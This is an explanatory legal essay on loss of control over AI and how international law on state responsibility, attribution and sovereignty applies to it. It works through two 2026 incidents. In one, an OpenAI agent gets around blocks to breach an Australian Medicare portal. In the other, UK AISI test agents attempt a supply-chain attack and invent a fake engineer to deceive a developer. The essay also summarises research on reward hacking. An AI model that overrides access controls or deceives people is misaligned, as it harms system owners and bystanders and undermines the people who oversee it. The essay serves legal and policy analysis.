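# Loss of control over AI and the categories of international law

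## Loss of control, and what international law needs before it applies

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It ranges from a single unauthorised act to a permanent loss. International law, the body of rules that states accept as binding on one another, has branches for weapons, human rights and trade, and general rules on when a state is responsible for harm. No branch deals specifically with AI systems that escape control. One view, the gap argument, is that the existing branches cannot cover the problem because each requires something that is missing here: a state that did wrong, an identifiable victim, or a connection with trade.

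The question became practical in 2026. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on the transfer of AI research to AI agents, reports that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. In one incident, a private company's agent entered a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. These incidents were limited, whereas most writing on loss of control is about far worse events, and a legal argument that works for one kind of event may fail for the other.

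### Misalignment and the degrees of loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or methods that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey by Yoshua Bengio and other experts, describes two ways this happens. First, developers may give a system a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Nobody in either experiment told the system to misbehave or wanted it to, which makes such cases awkward for a lawyer.

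Misalignment makes loss of control more likely but is distinct from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system with the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. In February 2026, before that summer's incidents, the report's experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities, and they distinguished these scenarios from ordinary cases in which a system does something nobody intended. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same narrow definition on the ground that catastrophic cases merit different treatment and urgency.

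The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models has a wider definition, which covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, show that the choice of definition can determine whether an incident counts as a loss of control. In their example, a coding system wiped a production database although its user had told it to change nothing. This is arguably a loss of control under the Code's definition, but not under the one in the Safety Report's 2025 edition, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", because people regained control easily.

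Stix and colleagues answer the difficulty with a scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and could put an economic cost on 12. From these they derived three degrees:

- *Deviation*: an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control*: an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
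- *Strict loss of control*: an event of maximal severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, a threshold that US agencies used in 2011 to mark a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The study acknowledges that its scale is rough. The scale is meant to combine severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) with persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but it uses the same cost estimate for both, so the chart cannot show an event that costs little but that nobody can stop. Money is also a poor guide to legality. An agent's intrusion into a foreign ministry's server might cost almost nothing and still raise a serious legal question. The vocabulary is still useful, and Apollo's summary of the study concludes that each degree calls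 for different legal obligations, which bears directly on the gap argument. The hacking attempts of 2026 look like Deviations. The owner of the attacked system can complain and the developer can still repair the fault, whereas a permanent catastrophe might leave nobody able to do either.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that even extensive discussions of the subject rarely establish what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, one group may be in control while another in the same situation has lost it. Control also exists at different levels, and a loss at a lower level need not spread to higher ones. If a company's agent breaks out of its test environment, the company has lost control of the agent, but the country's government may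 still be able to make the company switch off its servers. International law is concerned mainly with the government's position, because the government bears the duties.

### Whom international law binds

Most international obligations come from treaties or from custom. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary international law binds states because they generally follow its rules and accept them as law. These obligations usually reach companies only through states. A state takes on the obligation, then legislates, inspects or prosecutes to meet it.

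This indirectness is a handicap in governing AI. SCL's *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* points out that large technology firms often operate beyond the regulatory reach of states, which makes it hard to draft a treaty that regulates them effectively. But an AI developer has staff, offices and data centres somewhere, and the host state, meaning the state where the developer works or the system runs, has courts and police. It is often unclear whether international law obliges the host state to use them.

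A government also cannot defend itself by pointing out that its own law allowed the conduct. This rule is in Article 3 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), which lawyers usually call the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission (ILC) is the UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. The Articles are not a treaty, but states and courts accept much of the text as custom. Freeman and Van Ert's *State Responsibility for Breaches of Human Rights Law* notes that their subject matter is customary in origin.

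### When a state has committed a wrong

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The Articles contain only "secondary" rules, which determine when a state is responsible and what follows. The obligations themselves are "primary" rules, found in treaties and custom. Much of the dispute over AI depends on this distinction, because the secondary rules cannot help a state that is unable to identify a primary rule.

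The list includes no general requirement of intent or damage, though a layman might expect both. Some specific obligations do include a mental element, as the definition of genocide does. But there is no general rule requiring one, so it is not in itself a defence that no official meant an AI system to do harm.

Omissions matter even more for AI. The International Law Commission observes that claims based on a failure to act are at least as numerous as claims based on positive acts. It gives two examples from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania was responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other states. Its responsibility did not depend on proof that it had laid them. In the case of the US diplomats in Tehran, Iran was responsible because its authorities failed to take appropriate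 steps in circumstances that plainly called for them.

Attribution is the legal step of treating someone's conduct as the conduct of a state. According to the International Law Commission, an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group", so an AI agent's act is not by itself an act of a state. But people decided to build the agent, run it and leave it unsupervised, and the state can still be responsible if the harmful event is sufficiently connected to human conduct that is attributable to it.

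Whether conduct is attributed to a state depends on the actor's relation to that state. Under Article 4 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the conduct of a state organ is the state's own. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on military cyber operations, stresses this article and argues that if a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, it makes no difference who or what carried out the final step. Private conduct comes under Article 8, which makes it an act of the state if the person is "in fact acting" on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua*, a case about US support for rebels, the ICJ held that financing and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole were not enough to establish such control.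 A government that merely funds an AI company, or buys its models, would hardly meet that test. Article 8 concerns a state's control over people, whereas "loss of control" concerns people's control over AI. A company that cannot stop its own agent may be acting under state direction or entirely on its own account.

Obligations also differ in what they require of a state. Under an obligation of result, the state must bring about a particular outcome. If a treaty requires its parties to enact a uniform law, a state that does not enact it is in breach, and no other party has to prove a loss. Under an obligation of conduct, the state must make a proper effort, and it may have complied even though the harm occurred. Due diligence, which requires a state to take the measures reasonably expected of it, is an obligation of conduct. If states guaranteed one another that no AI system on their territory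 would do harm abroad, every escape that caused such harm would be a breach. If they owe only diligence, such an escape is not by itself a breach, and whether the state is responsible depends on what its government knew and could have done.

Responsibility of this sort always requires a wrong. Sometimes, however, a state has to pay for harm from a lawful activity, and lawyers usually call this liability. The ILC left it outside the Articles. A duty to compensate for lawful conduct, as when a government takes property for a public purpose, is itself a primary obligation, and the state commits a wrong only if it doesn't pay. Building and running advanced AI systems is generally lawful. If such a system harmed a foreign state even though everyone involved had been careful, that state would have to look outside the law of responsibility for a rule of strict liability, which is a duty to pay for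 damage whether or not anyone was at fault.

### The gap argument and the reply to it

The full gap argument is a reconstruction that joins three logically separate claims from more than one author.

The legal scholar Sayapin is the clearest advocate of the claim that there is no state wrongdoer. In *International Law for a Fragile World*, he argues that the core doctrines of international law presuppose traceable decisions and attributable conduct, whereas technological harm arises from interactions among code, data, institutions and infrastructure that no single actor controls. He notes that trading algorithms have set off crashes in financial markets within minutes, without malice or any central decision. He also argues that the Biological Weapons Convention, which states designed to counter deliberate misuse by other states, is poorly suited to a world of private laboratories and start-ups.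 By the time anyone has assigned responsibility, the harm may have spread and may be irreversible.

Sayapin writes that responsibility "persists in doctrine" while control over the systems weakens in practice. Some of his evidence also illustrates a different problem. People launched the NotPetya malware of 2017 and the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, and the difficulty was finding them and proving who they were. With a misaligned agent, the developer may be known within days, and the difficulty is that the developer is not a state and did not intend the act. A 2024 post on Verfassungsblog, a German site for legal commentary, highlights this difficulty by calling the Articles on State Responsibility "anthropocentric". It then turns from direct attribution to the state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of others. Under that approach, the host state is responsible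 for its own failure to act.

The claim that there is no identifiable victim is reconstructed from how human rights law works, and Sayapin does not make it. A human rights complaint typically starts from a person whom a state has failed to respect or protect. Before a loss of control, the risk falls on everyone, and no one can show that it falls on them in particular. The claim mostly fails after a Deviation, the kind of incident that has already happened, because the owner of a hacked system knows who was harmed. It would hold completely after a Strict loss of control, the catastrophe that most worries its proponents, because there would be no claimant and no court. Even there the claim has a limit, because a state can breach some obligations before any damage occurs.

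The claim that there is no trade connection is also a reconstruction, based on the scope of trade agreements. These restrain government measures that affect commerce in goods and services. An agent that breaks into a server is not a government measure, and the damage does not depend on anyone having imported anything. This claim is the easiest to grant and the least consequential, since few people would look to trade law for protection against accidents. It matters to the argument in combination with the others. If weapons law, human rights law and trade law all fail to apply, each for a different reason, a state that fears loss of control in another country has no specialised body of rules to invoke.

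An opposing view is that general international law applies to any technology. A post on Just Security, a site for legal and policy analysis, argues that the governance of AI agents should rest on existing law, norms and accountability mechanisms that are not specific to AI. The Articles on State Responsibility support this view within their scope. They cover all of states' international obligations, whether owed to another state, to individuals or to the international community as a whole, and Article 2 does not depend on which instrument caused the harm. Sayapin himself accepts that the principles of sovereignty and non-intervention apply in cyberspace, though he thinks their application there is uncertain. He proposes strengthening the existing duty of due diligence into a continuous obligation to anticipate risk, with mandatory assessments of high-impact AI systems before harm occurs.

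The two sides are therefore closer than they sound. That general law applies to AI does not establish that it contains an obligation which a particular government broke. And to show that an agent's act is not attributable to a state does not dispose of the state's own failure to supervise. Which side is right can only come out case by case, on four questions:

1. *Whose conduct is it?* It may be that of a state organ, of a private company acting under state direction, or of a government that failed to act while a company went its own way.
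2. *Which obligation did that conduct breach?* The answer has to name a treaty provision or a customary rule, and whether it demands a result or only diligence.
3. *Who can complain?* The ILC treats this as separate from the question of breach, so a state may have done wrong although no one has the standing to bring a claim.
4. *What remedy is available?* Responsibility for a wrong brings a duty to stop and to make reparation. Where there was no wrong, there is compensation only if some rule provides for it, and where the loss of control is permanent, neither stopping nor repairing may be possible.

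## The Medicare portal breach: a private company's agent enters a government system

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent run by the US company OpenAI broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the Australian government's universal health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The victim is a state that knows what happened and can complain, so the part of the gap argument about victims does not apply. It is much less clear that a state is responsible for the breach.

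### What the agent did

The agent was working on a question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays a later company statement, explains that OpenAI sets its models such questions on many subjects so that they learn to find and analyse public information. The model was experimental, OpenAI did not plan to release it, and it ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products.

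*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia that researchers use for aggregate figures. It was then between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, and still 18 June in the United States.

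Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the agent met blocks which clearly told it "no" and found a way around them. It used a flaw in the portal that, according to OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, let it send instructions through the public reporting page and make the server carry them out, without an account or a password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also made a trivial change to the server by creating a small test file, which it read back.

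OpenAI's account of the breach later became more serious. The company reported no evidence in its 10 September notice that the model had accessed credentials, and officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister. On 28 September, it said that the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI denied both times that the agent had reached any patient's records. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports Australian officials as saying that the portal is separate from the systems that hold individual claims. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and the incident is a Deviation on Apollo Research's scale.

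The company's agents had also visited three other Australian sites:

- At the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, a model used a public mapping tool, and the system returned configuration data and operational logs.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and queried a reporting system with it. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this material should have been accessible.
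- At the Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to bypass access controls failed, and what the agents did download appears to have been public.

Marles said on 24 September that the dealings with these three sites looked "entirely normal", which is hard to reconcile with the access key and the attempted bypasses. By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

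### How Australia found out

OpenAI did not notice the breach when it happened. In July other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then searched billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare breach. OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for security tips from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

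Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the mailbox. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Albanese disclosed it on 24 September while in New York for the UN General Assembly.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Even an identifiable victim may therefore depend on the developer to learn of a breach. OpenAI has sent such notices to more than 100 organisations worldwide.

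### Is the breach an act of the United States?

A state is not responsible for a private company's conduct merely because the company is based there. To treat the breach as an act of the United States, a claimant would have to show that OpenAI's conduct falls under one of the exceptions in the Articles on State Responsibility. The relevant conduct is that of OpenAI's staff, who set an experimental model to work on the open internet, not the agent's.

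*Article 5* covers a body that is not a state organ but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, provided it was acting in that capacity at the time. The International Law Commission's examples include a security firm that guards a prison and an airline with delegated powers of immigration control. For the article to apply here, US law would have to give OpenAI some governmental authority, and the company would have to have been exercising it when its agent entered the portal. Looking up spending on skin medicines to train a commercial product is not an exercise of governmental authority. A US law that licenses or regulates AI development would not be enough either, because the Commission excludes laws that merely permit an activity as part of general regulation.

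Article 8 covers conduct carried out on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a US official had told OpenAI to obtain the figures by breaking in, that instruction would be enough to attribute the breach to the United States. Without one, Australia would have to prove control, for which international courts have used two tests.

In *Nicaragua* the ICJ required "effective control" of the particular operation in which the violations took place. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found this test too strict for organised armed groups. In the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, it had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces had acted for Belgrade. It adopted a test of "overall control", which a state has if it finances and equips a group and helps plan and coordinate its military activity, even if it never orders the specific act. The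 ICJ rejected this as a test of state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, because it stretched the connection between the conduct of a state's organs and the state's responsibility almost to breaking point.

*Tadić* would hardly help Australia even if the ICJ had accepted it. The tribunal reserved the looser test for groups organised on roughly military lines. For individuals and other groups, it still looked for specific instructions about the particular act or public approval afterwards. A claimant who argued that a company is also a hierarchy, with managers who give orders, would still need evidence that US officials helped plan and coordinate OpenAI's training runs. Neither OpenAI nor Australia has suggested that they did.

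Neither court had to decide whether controlling the people who run an AI agent counts as controlling what the agent does. The rebels in Nicaragua knew what they were doing, and the dispute was over who controlled them. OpenAI's staff, however, learned of the intrusion about two months later, so even if US officials had directed them hour by hour, a court would still have to decide this question. Article 8 does not settle it. A court could hold that whoever controls the launch and can end the run controls the operation. If it instead required control over the act that caused the breach, a severe loss of control would itself defeat attribution.

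*Article 9* covers people who exercise governmental authority because the official authorities are absent or have failed, in circumstances that call for someone to do so. The usual example is Iran in 1979, where revolutionary guards carried out immigration and customs checks at Tehran airport before the new state had organised itself. The United States had a functioning government in June 2026. The article also requires the conduct itself to be an exercise of public authority. The agent's conduct would not meet that requirement even if, as one could argue, the government had defaulted on overseeing AI and left the companies to police themselves, because the agent was not policing anything.

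Under *Article 11*, private conduct can become an act of the state afterwards if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. After students seized the US embassy in Tehran, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the ICJ held that this turned it into an act of the state. In the Commission's view, merely approving of the conduct or admitting that it happened is not enough. The US government would have to accept the intrusion as its own, either in words or through unambiguous conduct, such as ordering OpenAI to keep the access open for government use. OpenAI has called the access unauthorised and apologised for it, and none of the reports mentions a US official defending it.

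### The same agent under a government contract

The result could change if OpenAI had been working for a government. Suppose a US health agency had hired the company to compare spending on medicines in several countries, and the same agent had broken into the same portal. Article 5 would still not apply, because the agency would have bought a service without delegating a public power. Under Article 8, the agency would have given the company instructions, but only to do research.

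The Commission's commentary covers this situation, though it was written with human contractors in mind. A state that gives lawful instructions to private persons does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The state's responsibility depends on whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. The health agency would argue that hacking has nothing to do with a statistical survey. Australia could answer that the agent broke in to finish the survey, and that after the incidents of 2026 no buyer of such a service could be surprised by a break-in. Australia's argument seems stronger for a contract signed after that summer, but no court has ruled on it.

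If officials had supervised the run closely enough to have effective control of it, the position would be different again. The breach would then be attributable to the United States even if the agent had ignored an instruction to use only public sources. And if a statute had authorised the contractor to conduct cyber operations on the state's behalf, Article 5 would apply together with Article 7, under which a body exercising governmental authority commits the state even when it exceeds its powers. (The same rule covers a state organ that runs its own agents.)

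The agent does the same thing in each version, and only the paperwork and the supervision differ. This gives governments a reason to supervise less, even though close supervision makes accidents less likely. A government that closely watches its contractor's agents is more likely to have their conduct attributed to it than one that orders a result and doesn't supervise the work.

### Which obligation would a state have breached?

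Even if attribution succeeded, Australia would have to identify an obligation that the United States had broken. The prohibition of force does not apply, since the agent damaged nothing. The principle of non-intervention protects matters that each state may decide for itself, including health spending, but the ICJ explained in *Nicaragua* that unlawful intervention also requires coercion. Reading statistics without permission does not force Australia to do anything. The coercion requirement would exclude most breaches by misaligned agents, which are typically aimed at obtaining information or computing power, or at completing a task, rather than at changing a government's policy. An agent that disabled a ministry's systems might have a coercive effect, but lawyers disagree about whether coercion must also be intended.

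No treaty covers this situation very well. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, to which both countries belong, requires its parties to criminalise intentional unauthorised access in their own law and to cooperate in investigating it. It does not expressly prohibit one party from entering another's network.

That leaves sovereignty, which states agree applies in cyberspace. They disagree on whether it is only a principle behind more specific rules or is itself a rule that a state breaks by entering another state's network without permission.

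The United Kingdom takes the narrowest view. In May 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, said he was not persuaded that the general principle of sovereignty creates a specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on unlawful intervention. The government restated this position in 2021. On this view, the Medicare breach would be lawful under international law even if a foreign intelligence service had carried it out.

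The US position is less categorical but would probably lead to the same result. Brian Egan, the State Department's Legal Adviser, said in 2016 that remote operations involving computers in another country do not in themselves violate international law, though some may. In 2020 Paul Ney, General Counsel of the Defense Department, found too little consistent state practice to conclude that customary law generally prohibits such operations without the other state's consent. Neither drew a precise line between lawful and unlawful operations, but an intrusion that copies aggregate statistics and leaves a test file behind is unlikely to count as unlawful under their approach.

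Australia has avoided saying clearly whether unauthorised access alone breaches sovereignty. In the legal statements on cyberspace that it published between 2017 and 2021, it relied mainly on the rules against force and intervention. It has a reason to be cautious because, like the other two countries, it has an intelligence agency that operates in foreign networks, and a broad rule would bind that agency too.

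Other governments go further. France said in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of its systems by a state may breach its sovereignty. In 2024 the African Union declared that a state acts unlawfully if it enters computer infrastructure on another state's territory without authorisation, however slight the effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, takes an intermediate view and treats sovereignty as a rule. The experts agreed that physical damage breaches it, generally accepted that a loss of function can do so too, and could not agree about lesser effects. They also counted interference with inherently governmental functions as a breach.

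If a state had been responsible for the Medicare breach, it would meet the African Union's test and perhaps the French one, but probably not the intermediate one. The portal kept working until Services Australia itself took it offline in September, and reading a government's statistics does not obviously interfere with its ability to publish them.

Australia's best precedent would be the other half of the *Corfu Channel* case. The British navy had swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, partly to secure evidence. The ICJ held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, without requiring proof of damage. But the British ships were physically in Albanian waters, whereas the agent only sent commands over the internet. The United Kingdom and the United States disagree with France and the African Union about whether such remote access violates sovereignty. A claim based on sovereignty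 would currently be arguable but weak, and it would require Australia to assert a rule that it has not clearly endorsed.

### How Australia responded

Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" and his own disappointment at the late notice. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI for technical details. The government also set up a task force to examine how it handles AI-related incidents and whether anyone had committed an offence. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026). It also promised technical support and an Australian task force with independent experts.

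The breach has so far led to no criminal charges. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the federal police as saying in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. A possible reason is that the basic offence of unauthorised access in Australia's Criminal Code requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Such a person is hard to find when the company discovered the access two months after it happened.

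On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from its review and accepted them all, but withheld the review itself. Albanese presented mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents as one of them, but Recommendation 3, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes it, is only that the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. Companies currently notify at their own discretion. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged this in parliament, and both said they would welcome a legal requirement. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government also plans an AI safety regulator with powers to impose significant penalties, and will introduce its bill in 2027.

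The review also suggested a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the intrusion, because the offence would be the company's own failure to act. The offence closely resembles due diligence between states in structure, but it would bind developers, and it would work only as far as Australia could enforce its law against a company whose staff and servers are mostly abroad. The government seems aware of this difficulty and wants Australia to become a host state itself. It is encouraging AI companies to train models there because it believes this would give the authorities more "access and influence".

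The official statements and press reports up to late November 2026 do not mention a legal claim or diplomatic protest by Australia against the United States, though a protest may have been confidential. Even if Australia has stayed silent, it has not necessarily lost any claim it has. Under the Articles, a state loses a claim only by waiving it or by conduct that amounts to acquiescence, and a few months of silence would hardly be enough.

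A claim would also have gained Australia little. For a breach that caused so little damage, the usual remedy between states is satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or a formal apology, perhaps with compensation for the cost of the investigation. OpenAI has already apologised to Australia, though in law a company's apology is not reparation by a state. To obtain anything from the United States, Australia would have to show that the country had itself failed to exercise due diligence over OpenAI, rather than attribute the company's conduct to it.

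## The UK AI Security Institute's test runs: a state body's agents act without permission

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, lost control of AI agents it was running. It had set them a hacking exercise in a simulated network, and some of them targeted real people on the internet. Australia's difficulty over the Medicare portal was that a private company had run the agent. Because a government body ran these agents, this is the hardest case for the claim that no state has committed a wrong when loss of control over AI causes harm.

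### The runs of 25 to 28 July

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent must solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. The Institute tested seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. Both choices were common in such tests.

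The Institute counted 19 actions that agents took on the live internet without authorisation, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, a model made by the US company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs in which the Institute used it, or about one in five. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not independent incidents.

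That effort was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach its users. The agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The project was unrelated to the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in the data it had collected.

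The person who raised the alarm was Sinan Can Demir, a Turkish computer science student at a university in Texas, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). Demir posted a warning on the project's page. The agent replied that the code was harmless, then joined the discussion under a second identity, posing as an engineer in Germany, to support its own claim and press the maintainer to accept the change. Demir began to wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone, but he checked again and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the code.

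Agents also sent malicious files to real people and left public notes that later agents found and used. The Institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. The Institute has found no real-world harm from the runs, so the incident is a mild Deviation on Apollo Research's scale. But it concedes that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

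### The Institute as a state organ

Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) places the Institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a government department is a clear example of a state organ. The Institute's research counts as state conduct even though a university or a company could have done the same work, because the test of governmental authority that excluded OpenAI under Article 5 does not apply to organs. The International Law Commission's commentary treats even an organ's commercial dealings as acts of the state.

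Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided that they were acting in their official capacity. Two arbitrations held Mexico responsible for the conduct of its soldiers on this basis. In *Youmans* (1926), troops sent to protect Americans from a mob joined the attack on them. In *Caire* (1929), officers shot a Frenchman who had refused to give them money, and Mexico was responsible because they had used the status and means that their position gave them. The United Kingdom would likewise be responsible if a researcher at the Institute had sent the malicious code from its systems during a test, against orders.

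It is less clear what the Institute had told its agents. AISI acknowledges that it had not specifically instructed them to avoid such use of the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. Shepparton News reports OpenAI's statement that the two actions by its model involved using the internet in ways the prompt forbade. If Article 7 applies to AI agents, the state is responsible whether or not it had prohibited the actions.

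It is doubtful, however, whether Article 7 applies to them. The article covers cases in which an organ, person or entity exceeds its authority. The Institute's staff did not exceed theirs, since they ran a test that the Institute had approved, and only the agents did something nobody had approved. Article 7 therefore helps a claimant only if an agent is itself an entity acting for the state. Otherwise the claimant has to show under Article 4 that the agent's output was part of the staff's conduct.

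### Is an agent's output the conduct of the organ that runs it?

One answer is that the agent is a tool. Bérénice Boutin takes this approach to military AI, arguing that a state acts through the people who use the system and that their conduct is attributable to the state whatever equipment they use. The approach suits the July runs quite well, because the Institute's staff chose the challenge, allowed internet access, turned off the filters and started each run. It would be odd if a government could avoid responsibility by leaving the last step to software.

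Calling the agent a tool does not settle how much of what followed was the staff's act. Firing a missile and hitting the target normally count as one act because whoever fires it has chosen the target, but nobody at the Institute chose the GitHub project. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on that summer's incidents, the UK minister for AI said that how an agent went about its task "was decided by the agent alone" (Narayan, 2026). A claimant could answer that setting a goal and leaving the method open is also a choice. The government could reply that its act was to run a test and that the attack was a consequence, like a fire that spreads from an army exercise. The claimant would be arguing that the United Kingdom tried to deceive a software developer, and the government that it ran a test without enough care. Either act is attributable to the state, but they would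 breach different obligations.

Other scholars would attribute the agent's acts directly to the state, much as the law does with a soldier's acts. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on designing agents that refuse to breach a chosen treaty, discusses two such scholars. Haataja argues that an "entity" in the Commission's texts needs no separate legal status in domestic law, so the term could include autonomous software. Pacholska, who writes about autonomous weapons, would class them as "state agents". That expression comes from early arbitral awards, and the ICJ defined "agent" very broadly in its 1949 opinion on injuries suffered in the service of the United Nations. However, the Court had people in mind, and its definition covers "any person" through whom an organisation acts.

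If this theory is right, inventing the German engineer was an act of the United Kingdom, and under Article 7 it does not matter that nobody had permitted it. The condition that the agent acted in an official capacity would also be easy to meet, because the agents were using the Institute's systems and, by the Institute's account, acting to complete the task it had set. An agent that left those systems to pursue an unrelated aim would be more like a deserter, and the reasoning in *Caire* would no longer apply. The case for attribution would therefore weaken as the misalignment became more serious.

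*Treaty-Following AI* proposes an "evolutive" reading of the Articles, meaning one that develops with the technology they apply to. The Commission's requirement that an act of the state involve some human action or omission might seem to exclude AI agents. The article replies that "some" is a low threshold, which the people who configure and prompt a system may well satisfy. It then offers three ways to attribute an agent's conduct without making the agent a legal person:

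- *Complete dependence.* In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ accepted that a group with no official status can be equated with a state organ if it depends completely on the state. An agent that runs only while the state supplies computing power would meet this test more easily than any militia.
- *Effective control.* This is the test under Article 8. The article relies on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, according to which a state's ability to order an operation to stop is a sign of such control. A state can normally switch off its own agent.
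- *Adoption.* Under Article 11, a state can accept conduct as its own. *Treaty-Following AI* calls this potentially the most straightforward route, but leaves open whether a state could do so in advance, for example in a treaty, or only after a particular act.

Adoption would not help a claimant here, because the Institute called the July actions unsanctioned and stopped them. As for control, the Institute switched its agents off within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and for three days the Institute could have stopped it but had no reason to, because nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The Institute also did not determine the course of the operation. *Treaty-Following AI* recognises a tension in saying that a state effectively controls an agent that may behave lawlessly. It responds that a state controls a machine by being able to interrupt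 it, rather than by deterring it as it would a person.

That response would be enough to attribute the July runs to the United Kingdom. But the state's control would end when it could no longer interrupt the agent, and an agent that had found computing power elsewhere would no longer depend on the state. The arguments from dependence and control would therefore cover an incident that staff contained in an hour but not a permanent loss of control, unless a court looked back to when the state launched the system.

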